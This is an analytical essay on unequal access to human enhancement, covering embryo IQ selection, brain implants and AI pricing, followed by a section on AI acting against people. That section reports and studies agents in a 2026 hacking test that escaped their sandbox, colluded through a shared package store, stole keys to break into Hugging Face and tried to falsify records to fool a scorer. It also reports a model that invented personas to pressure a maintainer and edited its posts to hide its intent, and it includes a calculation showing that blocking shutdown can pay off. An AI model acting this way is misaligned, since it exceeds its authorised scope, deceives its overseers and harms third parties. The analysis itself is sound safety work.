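Even if Kurzweil's medical predictions come true, a family in Southaven may not be able to afford the treatments. Rich parents already buy their children better schools and doctors, but a family can lose its money within a generation or two. Enhancement might let rich parents give their children a lasting biological or cognitive advantage. Those children would then earn more and could buy the next enhancement for their own children. This could happen only if the enhancement works, access depends on wealth, and everyone else has trouble catching up.

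### Genetic classes and equal dignity

The molecular biologist Lee Silver gave the best-known picture of where unequal access to genetic enhancement could lead in *Remaking Eden* (1997). He imagined the United States in 2350, when a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry added genes and run business, science and the media. The rest, the "Naturals", work for them in low-paid jobs. The two classes rarely intermarry, and Silver thought they might eventually become separate species. He saw no easy way to stop this in a society that lets parents spend their money on their children as they like.

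In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on the belief that all people share some essential human quality, however much they differ in looks or intelligence. He worried that people who changed their own biology might claim rights that others lacked.

*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) describes a related argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar. A rock has no moral status, a sheep has some, and a person has more, so a being far more capable than a person might have more still. Agar fears that radically enhanced "post-persons" could treat ordinary people as people now treat animals, using them in medical experiments and rescuing them last after disasters, and might even be morally justified in doing so.

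Nick Bostrom replied to such fears in 2005 that people can grant dignity to posthumans without losing any themselves, just as societies have extended full rights to groups they once excluded. Allen Buchanan denies that enhancement could raise anyone's moral status above a person's. People already differ greatly in intelligence, and those who are more intelligent don't get extra votes.

These replies show that unequal abilities need not bring unequal rights, but not that the enhanced would respect everyone else's rights. Excluded groups usually had to fight for equality, and it helped that employers needed their labour and armies needed them as soldiers. People whose labour nobody needed would have less bargaining power.

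### The cost of enhancing a few

Other objections concern limited resources, and apply even if enhancement creates no new species or ruling class. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, points out that there isn't enough money to enhance everyone, and that enhancement uses up resources that sick people need (an opportunity cost). Hofmann also reports Erik Malmquist's argument that preventing disease is more urgent, because disease can stop people from pursuing any kind of happiness. Almeida and Diogo (2019), in *Human enhancement*, think the question of resources is crucial whatever one's moral views.

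The objection that money for enhancement could be spent on more urgent needs, such as malaria treatment, is strongest when a government pays or when enhancement takes up the time of doctors who are already in short supply. It is weaker when parents spend their own money, because a couple who don't buy an embryo test may buy a car instead, and the same objection isn't treated as a reason to ban cars.

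Defenders of enhancement also reject the distinction between enhancement and treatment. The philosopher Julian Savulescu regards every treatment as a kind of enhancement, since both aim at a person's well-being. John Harris thinks even a clear distinction would not matter morally. If they are right, unequal access is a reason to widen access, as governments do with vaccines, and a ban would only deprive those who could have had enhancement of its benefits. Some defenders want public funding for cognitive enhancement.

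Hofmann thinks advocates of enhancement often assume that more of something, such as memory or years of life, is better. He wants evidence that a particular change improves people's lives before anyone pursues it. Claims that unequal access is unfair need the same evidence, because people who can't afford an enhancement lose nothing if it doesn't work.

### Benefits for everyone and advantages in rank

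Some enhancements, such as protection against cancer, would help a person no matter how many others had them. Others would help only by giving a person an advantage over someone else. Economists call these positional goods, and Bostrom's example is height. Tall men tend to earn more, but if every man grew by ten centimetres, none would gain an advantage and all would need longer beds. Hofmann finds the same distinction, between competitive advantage and intrinsic benefit, in the work of Michael Bess, the historian who criticised Kurzweil's extrapolations.

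Some benefits of intelligence depend on how a person ranks against others. If one person of average intelligence gained five IQ points, that person would pass about 13% of the population and might win a university place from someone else. If everyone gained five points, the same people would get the places, but the population might make fewer mistakes, understand its doctors better and invent more.

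A fair policy depends on whether an enhancement is useful only for getting ahead of others. With cancer protection, leaving people out causes the harm, so the remedy is to give them access. Subsidizing extra height for everyone would spend money without giving anyone an advantage. Bostrom therefore argued in 2003 for promoting enhancements that bring wider benefits and not those that only improve a person's rank. This is hard to apply to intelligence, because the same five IQ points may help someone both discover a new drug and take another person's job. The poor could still gain overall if they could afford the drug.

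### Brain implants in late 2026

Kurzweil expects devices in the brain to help people merge with machines. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Elon Musk has a similar hope. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. Neuralink's implant sits in the skull and records signals through flexible threads in the brain. Software decodes which movements the person is trying to make and moves a cursor accordingly.

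Neuralink said in November 2026 that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies. It also announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a "pivotal" trial, a late-stage study to gather the evidence a company needs to apply for permission to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and doesn't cure paralysis.

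The measured results of brain implants are impressive for people who can't move. A person with working hands controls a mouse at about 8 to 10 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), one Neuralink participant passed 10 bits per second in his first week, and others typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. The company hopes to reach 140 words per minute, the speed of conversation. These figures come from Neuralink, which also says the device has caused no serious harm, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. Threads pulled out of place in the first patient's brain, and after the company changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 people.

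University researchers have reported similar progress. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), one participant typed 22 words per minute at home with a word error rate of 1.6%, and the other was slower. Paradromics, which is developing a rival implant, describes on its page *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. The system identified over 99% of the words he tried to say.

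China has gone further towards ordinary medical use. Its regulator approved an implant called NEO on 13 March 2026, and surgeons in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026). NEO has eight sensors that rest on the membrane around the brain, so surgeons don't put anything into the brain itself. The patient uses it to control an air-powered glove that closes the hand. *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*, an article in People's Daily, reports that every trial patient's grip improved to some degree, though People's Daily is state media describing a national success.

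So far, brain implants have reduced an inequality between people who can move and people who can't. None of these implants gives a healthy person an advantage, since forty words per minute is slower than many people type and less than a third as fast as they talk. Neuralink pays for the operation and chooses participants by their medical condition, so wealth doesn't decide who gets its implant. NEO has reportedly received a code in China's health insurance system, which could make it easier to afford (Arora, 2026, *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink*).

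Contrary Research, which writes for investors, says that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that the implants are safe. Musk predicted in October 2026 that people with the implant would communicate faster than the fastest speakers and typists within a few years. Neuralink has published no figures to support this. Even if he is right, faster output would not necessarily mean better thinking, since typing speed isn't what limits most people who write slowly.

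### Choosing embryos by predicted IQ

Embryo selection is closer to what Silver described, because parents can already buy it for a healthy child. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. Laboratories have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases such as sickle cell anaemia. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that American start-ups have moved beyond these diseases to promise smarter and healthier children, and that the new tests have divided scientists.

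New tests for embryo selection use polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences. They don't alter an embryo's DNA. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 for the test and its competitor Herasight charged up to $50,000. A cycle of IVF in the United States often costs another $15,000 to $20,000.

In September 2026, Nucleus advertised a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the test would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the expected gain is half as large. The company's whitepaper puts the gain at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

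One can check these figures from the accuracy that Nucleus claims. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population. If the IQs of brothers and sisters correlate at about 0.5, the standard deviation among one couple's possible children is 15 × √0.5 ≈ 10.6. Nucleus says that its score explains about 19% of the variance between siblings, so the predictions for the couple's embryos have a standard deviation of

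√0.19 × 10.6 ≈ 4.6 points.

The highest of five random values from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten averages 1.54. Multiplying these by 4.6 gives 5.4 and 7.1 points, close to the whitepaper's figures.

In a 2019 paper in *Cell*, researchers estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. By the same arithmetic, a gain of 2.5 points corresponds to a score that explains about 4% of the variance between siblings. The two estimates can both be right if scores now explain nearly five times as much of that variance. This improvement would only roughly double the gain, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance explained.

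An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. If the score explains 19% of the variance, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent person about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If parents choose the highest-scoring of five, there is still about a 30% chance that the child will be less intelligent than the average of the children they could have had.

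The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended in September 2026 that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was "nascent and unproven" and that doctors should not yet use it.

Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* raises two scientific problems. The first is that people with similar genes often live in similar circumstances, so a score may include effects of money or neighbourhood that look genetic. Nucleus partly addresses this by testing its score on about 40,000 siblings, who mostly grew up in the same homes. The second is that scores work poorly for people whose ancestry isn't represented in the data. Nucleus has less of an answer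 to this, because the siblings were all of European ancestry. A family from Nigeria might get little benefit even if the test were free.

The measure of intelligence is also narrow, because the score predicts results on a short reasoning test that adult volunteers took for the UK Biobank, a British research project. Nobody has yet followed children chosen in this way to adulthood to check the predictions. Genes also affect several traits, so choosing an embryo for intelligence could bring other traits that the parents didn't want. Almeida and Diogo give the example of CCR5, the gene that a Chinese scientist tried to disable in twin girls born in 2018. Losing it protects against HIV but seems to make influenza more dangerous.

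A gain of five IQ points would not create a ruling class. A 2018 review by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points, and rich parents already buy plenty of education. Silver's scenario requires the gains to accumulate. If the members of a group chose embryos in every generation, married only each other and gained five points each time, they would be 50 points ahead after ten generations. That would take about 300 years, ending close to Silver's date of 2350. If a member married an outsider, their child would inherit on average only half the gain. Even for a closed group, the 50-point total is probably too high, because repeated selection leaves less variation to choose from.

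### Will enhancement become nearly free?

Kurzweil answers the worry that only a rich elite will have access to enhancement by arguing that new technologies are expensive only while they don't work very well. By the time they work well, he says, they are cheap, and eventually they are almost free. Early mobile phones, for example, were heavy, cost thousands of dollars and could only make calls. Billions of people now own much better ones.

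The falling price of AI supports his argument well. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between late 2022 and late 2024. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The price fell by a factor of about 286, so it halved about every three months.

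But by late 2024, GPT-3.5 was far behind the best models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best models on benchmarks has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are often larger and produce far more text while they reason. Kurzweil is right that any given level of ability soon becomes cheap, but the best models can become more expensive to use at the same time.

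A difference in money then becomes a difference in time. If the best model costs 100 times what a poorer user can pay, and the price of its level of ability falls tenfold a year, that user has to wait

log 100 / log 10 = 2 years.

If next year's best model costs three times as much to run as this year's, the same user will wait almost two and a half years for it. A subsidy or a decision by the company to charge less could shorten the wait.

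Kurzweil's answer works better for software than for anything that requires an operation. Medical technology may not get cheap so quickly, since it needs surgeons, nurses and operating rooms. Suppose IVF costs $20,000 and an embryo test $6,000. Making the test free would cut the total by only 23%. Reading a human genome has become more than ten thousand times cheaper since 2001, but the price of IVF has not fallen nearly as much.

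### Models that money can't buy

Some people can't get the best AI at any price. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. It had placed the model's hacking abilities in its highest risk category, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI said it planned to expand access over time. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of September.

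There are good reasons for such limits. A tool that finds weaknesses in software helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. If trusted users get it first, they can repair widely used programs before criminals have the same tool, which makes everyone who runs those programs safer, including people without access to the tool.

Restricted access to an AI model that finds software weaknesses does not benefit everyone equally. A large bank may get early access while a small hospital has to wait, and because the hospital's software is unusual, nobody else will look for its weaknesses. The company that built the model also decides whom to trust, and it may prefer its customers or its own country. Lower prices would not help anyone it excludes. Restrictions would be easier to defend if companies published their criteria, let rejected applicants appeal and set a date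 for reviewing each limit.

AI companies can use their models before anyone else. OpenAI used an unreleased model to write the 722 mathematics manuscripts it published in October. If models help to build better models, the company gains from this head start in a way its customers can't.

### How much a delay matters

How far behind a latecomer falls depends on the length of the delay and on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles at a constant rate, then

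gap = 2^(delay / doubling time).

Some estimates of AI progress in 2026 put the doubling time for capability at about four months. At that rate, capability would double six times in two years, so a two-year-old system would be 1/64 as capable as the latest one. If capability doubled only every two years, the older system would be half as capable.

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
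|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times behind | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 64 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 years | About 33,000 | 32 | 5.7 |

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a new technology took about ten years to spread from its first users to everyone else, and that this delay would shrink to five years within a decade and to two or three years within two decades. He expects the delay to shrink because progress itself is speeding up. But if the doubling time shrinks at the same rate, latecomers remain just as far behind. A ten-year delay with a two-year doubling time leaves them 2^5 = 32 times behind, and so does a five-year delay with a one-year doubling time.

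Under the weak reading, enhancement has a limit, so the gap eventually closes. Someone who gets a memory drug ten years late misses ten years of its benefits, which is unfair, but then remembers as well as everyone else.

The strong reading has no such limit near the present human level. People who received the first enhancement could use their greater abilities to design the next, and might be several enhancements ahead by the time everyone else received the first. If growth were faster than exponential, even a constant delay would produce a widening relative gap. In Moravec's equation, capability is one divided by the time left before it becomes infinite. With a two-year delay, the leaders are 1.2 times as capable as the latecomers ten years before that date, 3 times as capable one year before it, and 25 times as capable one month before it. A small group could gain control of everyone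 else's access to enhancement.

Delay would also cause deaths. Around 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that become more common with age. If a treatment could stop ageing altogether, many of the people who died waiting for it would have lost centuries of life. Delaying a cancer drug also causes deaths, but the people who die lose fewer years of life, because they would still have aged.

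Several things would weaken this conclusion. The figure of 64 refers to the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which is what METR's doubling time measures. A system that handles tasks 64 times as long doesn't necessarily give its owner 64 times as much income or power. Returns to intelligence may fall, as Amodei expects in areas where the speed of the outside world limits progress. Latecomers may also be able to skip the older versions and start with the newest one, as many people in poor countries got a mobile phone without having had a landline. Their disadvantage would then end after two years, unless the people ahead had used that time to gain something that latecomers can't buy, such as control over land, chips or governments.

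### Enhancement in small steps

Brennan proposes a middle way between banning radical enhancement and pursuing it as fast as possible. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which takes people to the edge of present human abilities or slightly past it, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. He fears that a radically enhanced adult would find their old life boring and irrelevant, and so would effectively stop being the same person. Brennan thinks this argument applies only to sudden change. A society could adopt a moderate enhancement, let it become normal for a generation, and then decide whether to take another step. After many steps, people would be radically enhanced by our standards, though nobody would have changed much in their own lifetime.

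Brennan calls this "weak transhumanism". The word "weak" describes the path, because the destination belongs to the strong reading, as it does with Max More's surge. Three rules keep the steps small for each person:

- An enhancement may raise an individual only moderately above their own baseline.
- Doctors measure this baseline at the age of two or later.
- Some enhancements therefore have to happen before birth or in early childhood, before the child has a settled identity to lose.

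Each generation would vote on whether to continue. If the only available next step were a radical one, people would have to stop.

The slow pace gives time to notice side effects and to extend each step to everyone before the next begins, but the three rules don't require that everyone be included. Silver's GenRich could follow all three and still leave the Naturals behind, because a gain of five IQ points per generation is moderate even if only their children get it. A society that wanted to avoid genetic classes would need a further rule, such as offering each enhancement free to all parents before allowing the next. It would also have to persuade other countries to do the same, or its richest citizens could travel abroad for enhancements.

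Brennan discusses people who fall behind, but mainly those who refuse enhancement, as the Amish refuse much modern technology. If they later changed their minds, Brennan would let them catch up in one radical step, after a medical assessment and with full consent. This would put their identity at risk, and Brennan compares the procedure to voluntary euthanasia. That risk may be acceptable for someone who freely refused enhancement, but it is much harder to justify for someone whose parents couldn't afford the earlier steps. They would have to risk becoming a different person to get what richer people received in infancy without that risk.

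The plan also works better for genes than for machines. A generation lasts about 30 years, so a society would have time to debate each change to its children. An implant that connected the brain to an AI system might improve with every software update, and if the AI's abilities doubled every four months, they would double 90 times in the 30 years before the next vote. Brennan sets aside the danger of an intelligence explosion as mainly a problem for AI outside the human body. Kurzweil's merger of humans with AI would remove that separation, and a moderate implant could then become a radical one overnight.

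## Machines acting against people: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

An AI system doesn't have to hate people to harm them. Vinge wrote that a superintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, but he didn't mean that it would be cruel. People don't hate rabbits, but they build roads across the fields where rabbits live. Eden describes this indifference. However, a machine with no interest in people might also leave them alone, so the argument needs a reason why the machine's goals would conflict with people's goals.

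### Harmless goals and harmful means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things even though nobody had programmed it to, because it can't play chess while it is off and it plays better with more computing power.

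Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not share human values. He also claimed that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal, such as staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources. Philosophers call these instrumental goals, because an agent pursues them for the sake of something else.

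A small calculation shows how such a goal arises. Suppose that an AI system gets one point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. It succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will stop it first. If it leaves them free to do so, its expected score is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

If the system prevents its operators from stopping it, and the effort lowers its chance of success to 85%, its expected score is 0.85. Blocking the operators is the better strategy, although the task has nothing to do with survival. A penalty of more than 0.13 points for blocking them would reverse the result. The designers therefore have to make the system give weight to what its operators want, and Good assumes they have managed this when he requires the machine to be docile.

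### Do machines have drives or fixed goals?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that machines won't want power unless people build in the urge to dominate, which evolved in social animals and doesn't come with intelligence. This is a good objection to films about robot uprisings, but the system in the calculation has no such urge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. Even without an urge to dominate, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would build such a machine without safeguards. The two therefore disagree about whether designers know how to build safeguards that work.

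Another objection is that Omohundro and Bostrom imagine an agent with a single fixed goal by which it ranks every outcome. Today's AI systems learn from many different tasks, and the next instruction can change what they are trying to do. Defenders can answer that a goal needs to last only as long as the task, since an agent that works on one problem for several days has plenty of time to gather resources for it. But this answer weakens the case for a long-term plot against humanity, because an agent whose goal ends with the task has less reason to plan one.

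The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that an imaginary agent with randomly selected desires would tend to leave less to chance, keep more options open and preserve its desires, but he found no general tendency to seek resources or survival. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe. But real AI systems don't have random desires. People give them jobs that require data, computing power and access to other machines, which are the resources the agents sought in July 2026.

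### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gave an AI agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to use to obtain a "flag", a secret piece of data that proves a successful break-in. The instructions allowed no other method. The agents were supposed to work separately, each in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access). OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability.

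Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model at OpenAI. The company did not include impossible tasks on purpose. It can be hard to tell whether a weakness is usable.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards included in the public version.

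### From a message board to an attack

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote as they went. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

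On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents that shared a store of software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes for the others in the store, and it asked them for ideas. Other agents soon found the notes and began writing their own, often with excitement. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

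The impossible tasks drove most of this activity. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any of the others.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and according to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

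Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer. One agent coordinated the work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to falsify the records of their own work. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys that users had exposed on the internet. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and on 11 July the agents broke into its systems to look for information about the test in its private files. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

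The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped running, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### How the companies found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI came forward five days later. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

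OpenAI discovered the agents' connection to the attack while investigating a 19 July alert about a later intrusion, in which agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own computer system. Staff found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face about the keys and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI could have found out much sooner. In May, one of its teams had seen agents in training use a similar message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents communicating through the software store. The people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the store and it crashed.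 OpenAI replaced it, fixed the flaw the agents had used and restarted the tests. Within about a day the agents had found another way to communicate.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding the solutions, and Fortune (2026) likewise described them as looking for answers in the company's datasets. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already convinced that their own tasks had no solution.

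METR based this on the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. METR judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives overlap, since an agent might read another agent's record to find a solution or to see how the scorer had judged it.

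These figures are less reliable than they look. The records were too long for three people to read, so METR classified them using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and had no time to check the results carefully. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives seem more innocent than they were. OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential material from the published text, though METR says it stands by its conclusions.

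The agents' reasoning leaves less doubt about whether they knew the attack was off limits. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

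A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and left them alone, although it kept using stolen keys. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and another agent vetoed this as manipulation. The agents evidently had some idea of what people would object to, but this rarely stopped them.

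### Resources without self-preservation

The agents' pursuit of resources fits the theory of instrumental goals fairly well, because it was not part of their task but could help with almost any task. In the same sample of 100 agents, 66 had expressed a general interest in gaining shared equipment or keys. The agents also took over a computing environment rented by another company's customer, because it gave them a more convenient route to the internet.

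Their attitude to survival was different. The group needed volunteers for experiments that could crash an agent or ruin its chances, and coordinators looked for agents with little time left. One agent still had a very large budget but believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway. Other agents urged it to give up its run for the group, and it eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Bostrom could reply that staying in operation is valuable only while it serves a goal. That explains why the agent didn't mind stopping, but not why it gave in to the others, whose success would do nothing for its own task.

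The agents started with separate tasks and then adopted the aims of a group they had only just discovered, which makes the objection about single fixed goals look less reassuring. A system whose goals can change in this way won't necessarily pursue one aim without limit, but by the third day its operators may not know what it is working on.

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. Agents had learned by trial and error and received a reward for each success, sometimes even when they had cheated. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a social media post that showed a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI had never told the model to break into things, but had unintentionally rewarded it for doing so. The company's review found that this sort of conduct became more common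 as training went on.

### The British test and Anthropic's disclosure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so these rates could easily differ in another test.

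In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

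Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI's announcement, the company had searched its own test records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The review covered more than 141,000 runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The low rate of incidents is a poor guide to how often a model would do this if it had the chance, because the total includes runs in which the model never reached the internet.

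Mythos 5 was also involved, and published a harmful software package. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model correctly recognised that publishing the package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Casar's office also complains that nobody noticed the earliest incident, in April, for about three months.

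### Bad test conditions and bad conduct

People made mistakes in all three cases, and it would be unfair to blame the models for those. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the models in Anthropic's tests could reach the internet only because another company had set up the environment incorrectly, whereas the British institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

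| Tests | Conditions that people created | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Impossible tasks, and a shared software store with unknown flaws | Escaped the sandbox, worked together without permission and attacked Hugging Face |
| AI Security Institute | Open internet access, no rules about its use, and incorrect instructions in some runs | Invented people and tried to slip harmful code into public software |
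| Anthropic | An internet connection that was there by mistake | Entered the systems of three organisations |

An internet connection explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it broke in. The agents could have stopped and reported that they were unable to finish. In this sense they chose what they did, whether or not they have anything like human intentions. The clearest evidence comes from the British test, where some runs had incorrect instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules, but in others an agent went beyond the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

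A model's belief that it is in a simulation is a partial excuse. Nobody objects when a hacking program attacks imaginary companies, and AISI says its evidence about what the agents believed is mixed. But an agent that isn't sure whether its target is real can refrain from attacking, and if it guesses wrong, someone else suffers the consequences. The excuse is also weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, because one agent described what it had found there as evidence of a real security breach.

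### Harm from limited machines

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilled hackers, but nowhere near superintelligent. They organised a huge effort to fool a check that didn't exist. They confidently predicted when their machines would restart and were wrong. Some hoped that Hugging Face's computers would be connected to their own test, but the computers weren't. The agents also got in one another's way, and one accidentally impersonated another.

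Despite this, they acted against the interests of OpenAI, which wanted an accurate measurement, and of Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. So the concern about machines acting against people doesn't depend on the strong reading or on a further surge in AI capabilities. A surge would make such agents harder to stop, though, as Kirk-Giannini and Davidson warn even for the weak hypothesis.

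The evidence doesn't suggest that the agents wished to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This offers little reassurance, because the indifference argument predicts that an AI can do harm while pursuing another goal, without wishing to hurt anyone.

People also did not lose control permanently. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after it understood the alert, and by 25 July it had shut down all training and use of the research model. But it had been unaware of the attack for nine days, and as far as anyone at METR could tell, the runs seem to have ended on 12 July by luck. The effects also outlasted the agents that caused them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain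 administrator access.

A takeover would require much more than the agents did in this attack. They were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they planned to gain power over people or continue after the test ended. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### How sceptics interpret the incidents

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models are. AI companies do benefit from looking powerful. But Hugging Face had already gone to the police when OpenAI came forward. The British institute has no model to sell, and its incident, which its own security team uncovered, was embarrassing.

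A more serious sceptical view is that the tests were too artificial to be good evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents at the same time. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers use, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It also found that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The British institute says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

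This is good evidence that ordinary users face a much smaller risk. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If 5% of agents misbehave without the safeguards, 0.05% misbehave with them, which is still 25 out of 50,000. In July one agent's notes attracted more than a thousand others. AI companies will also keep using powerful models in internal research and testing, where they often switch the safeguards off.

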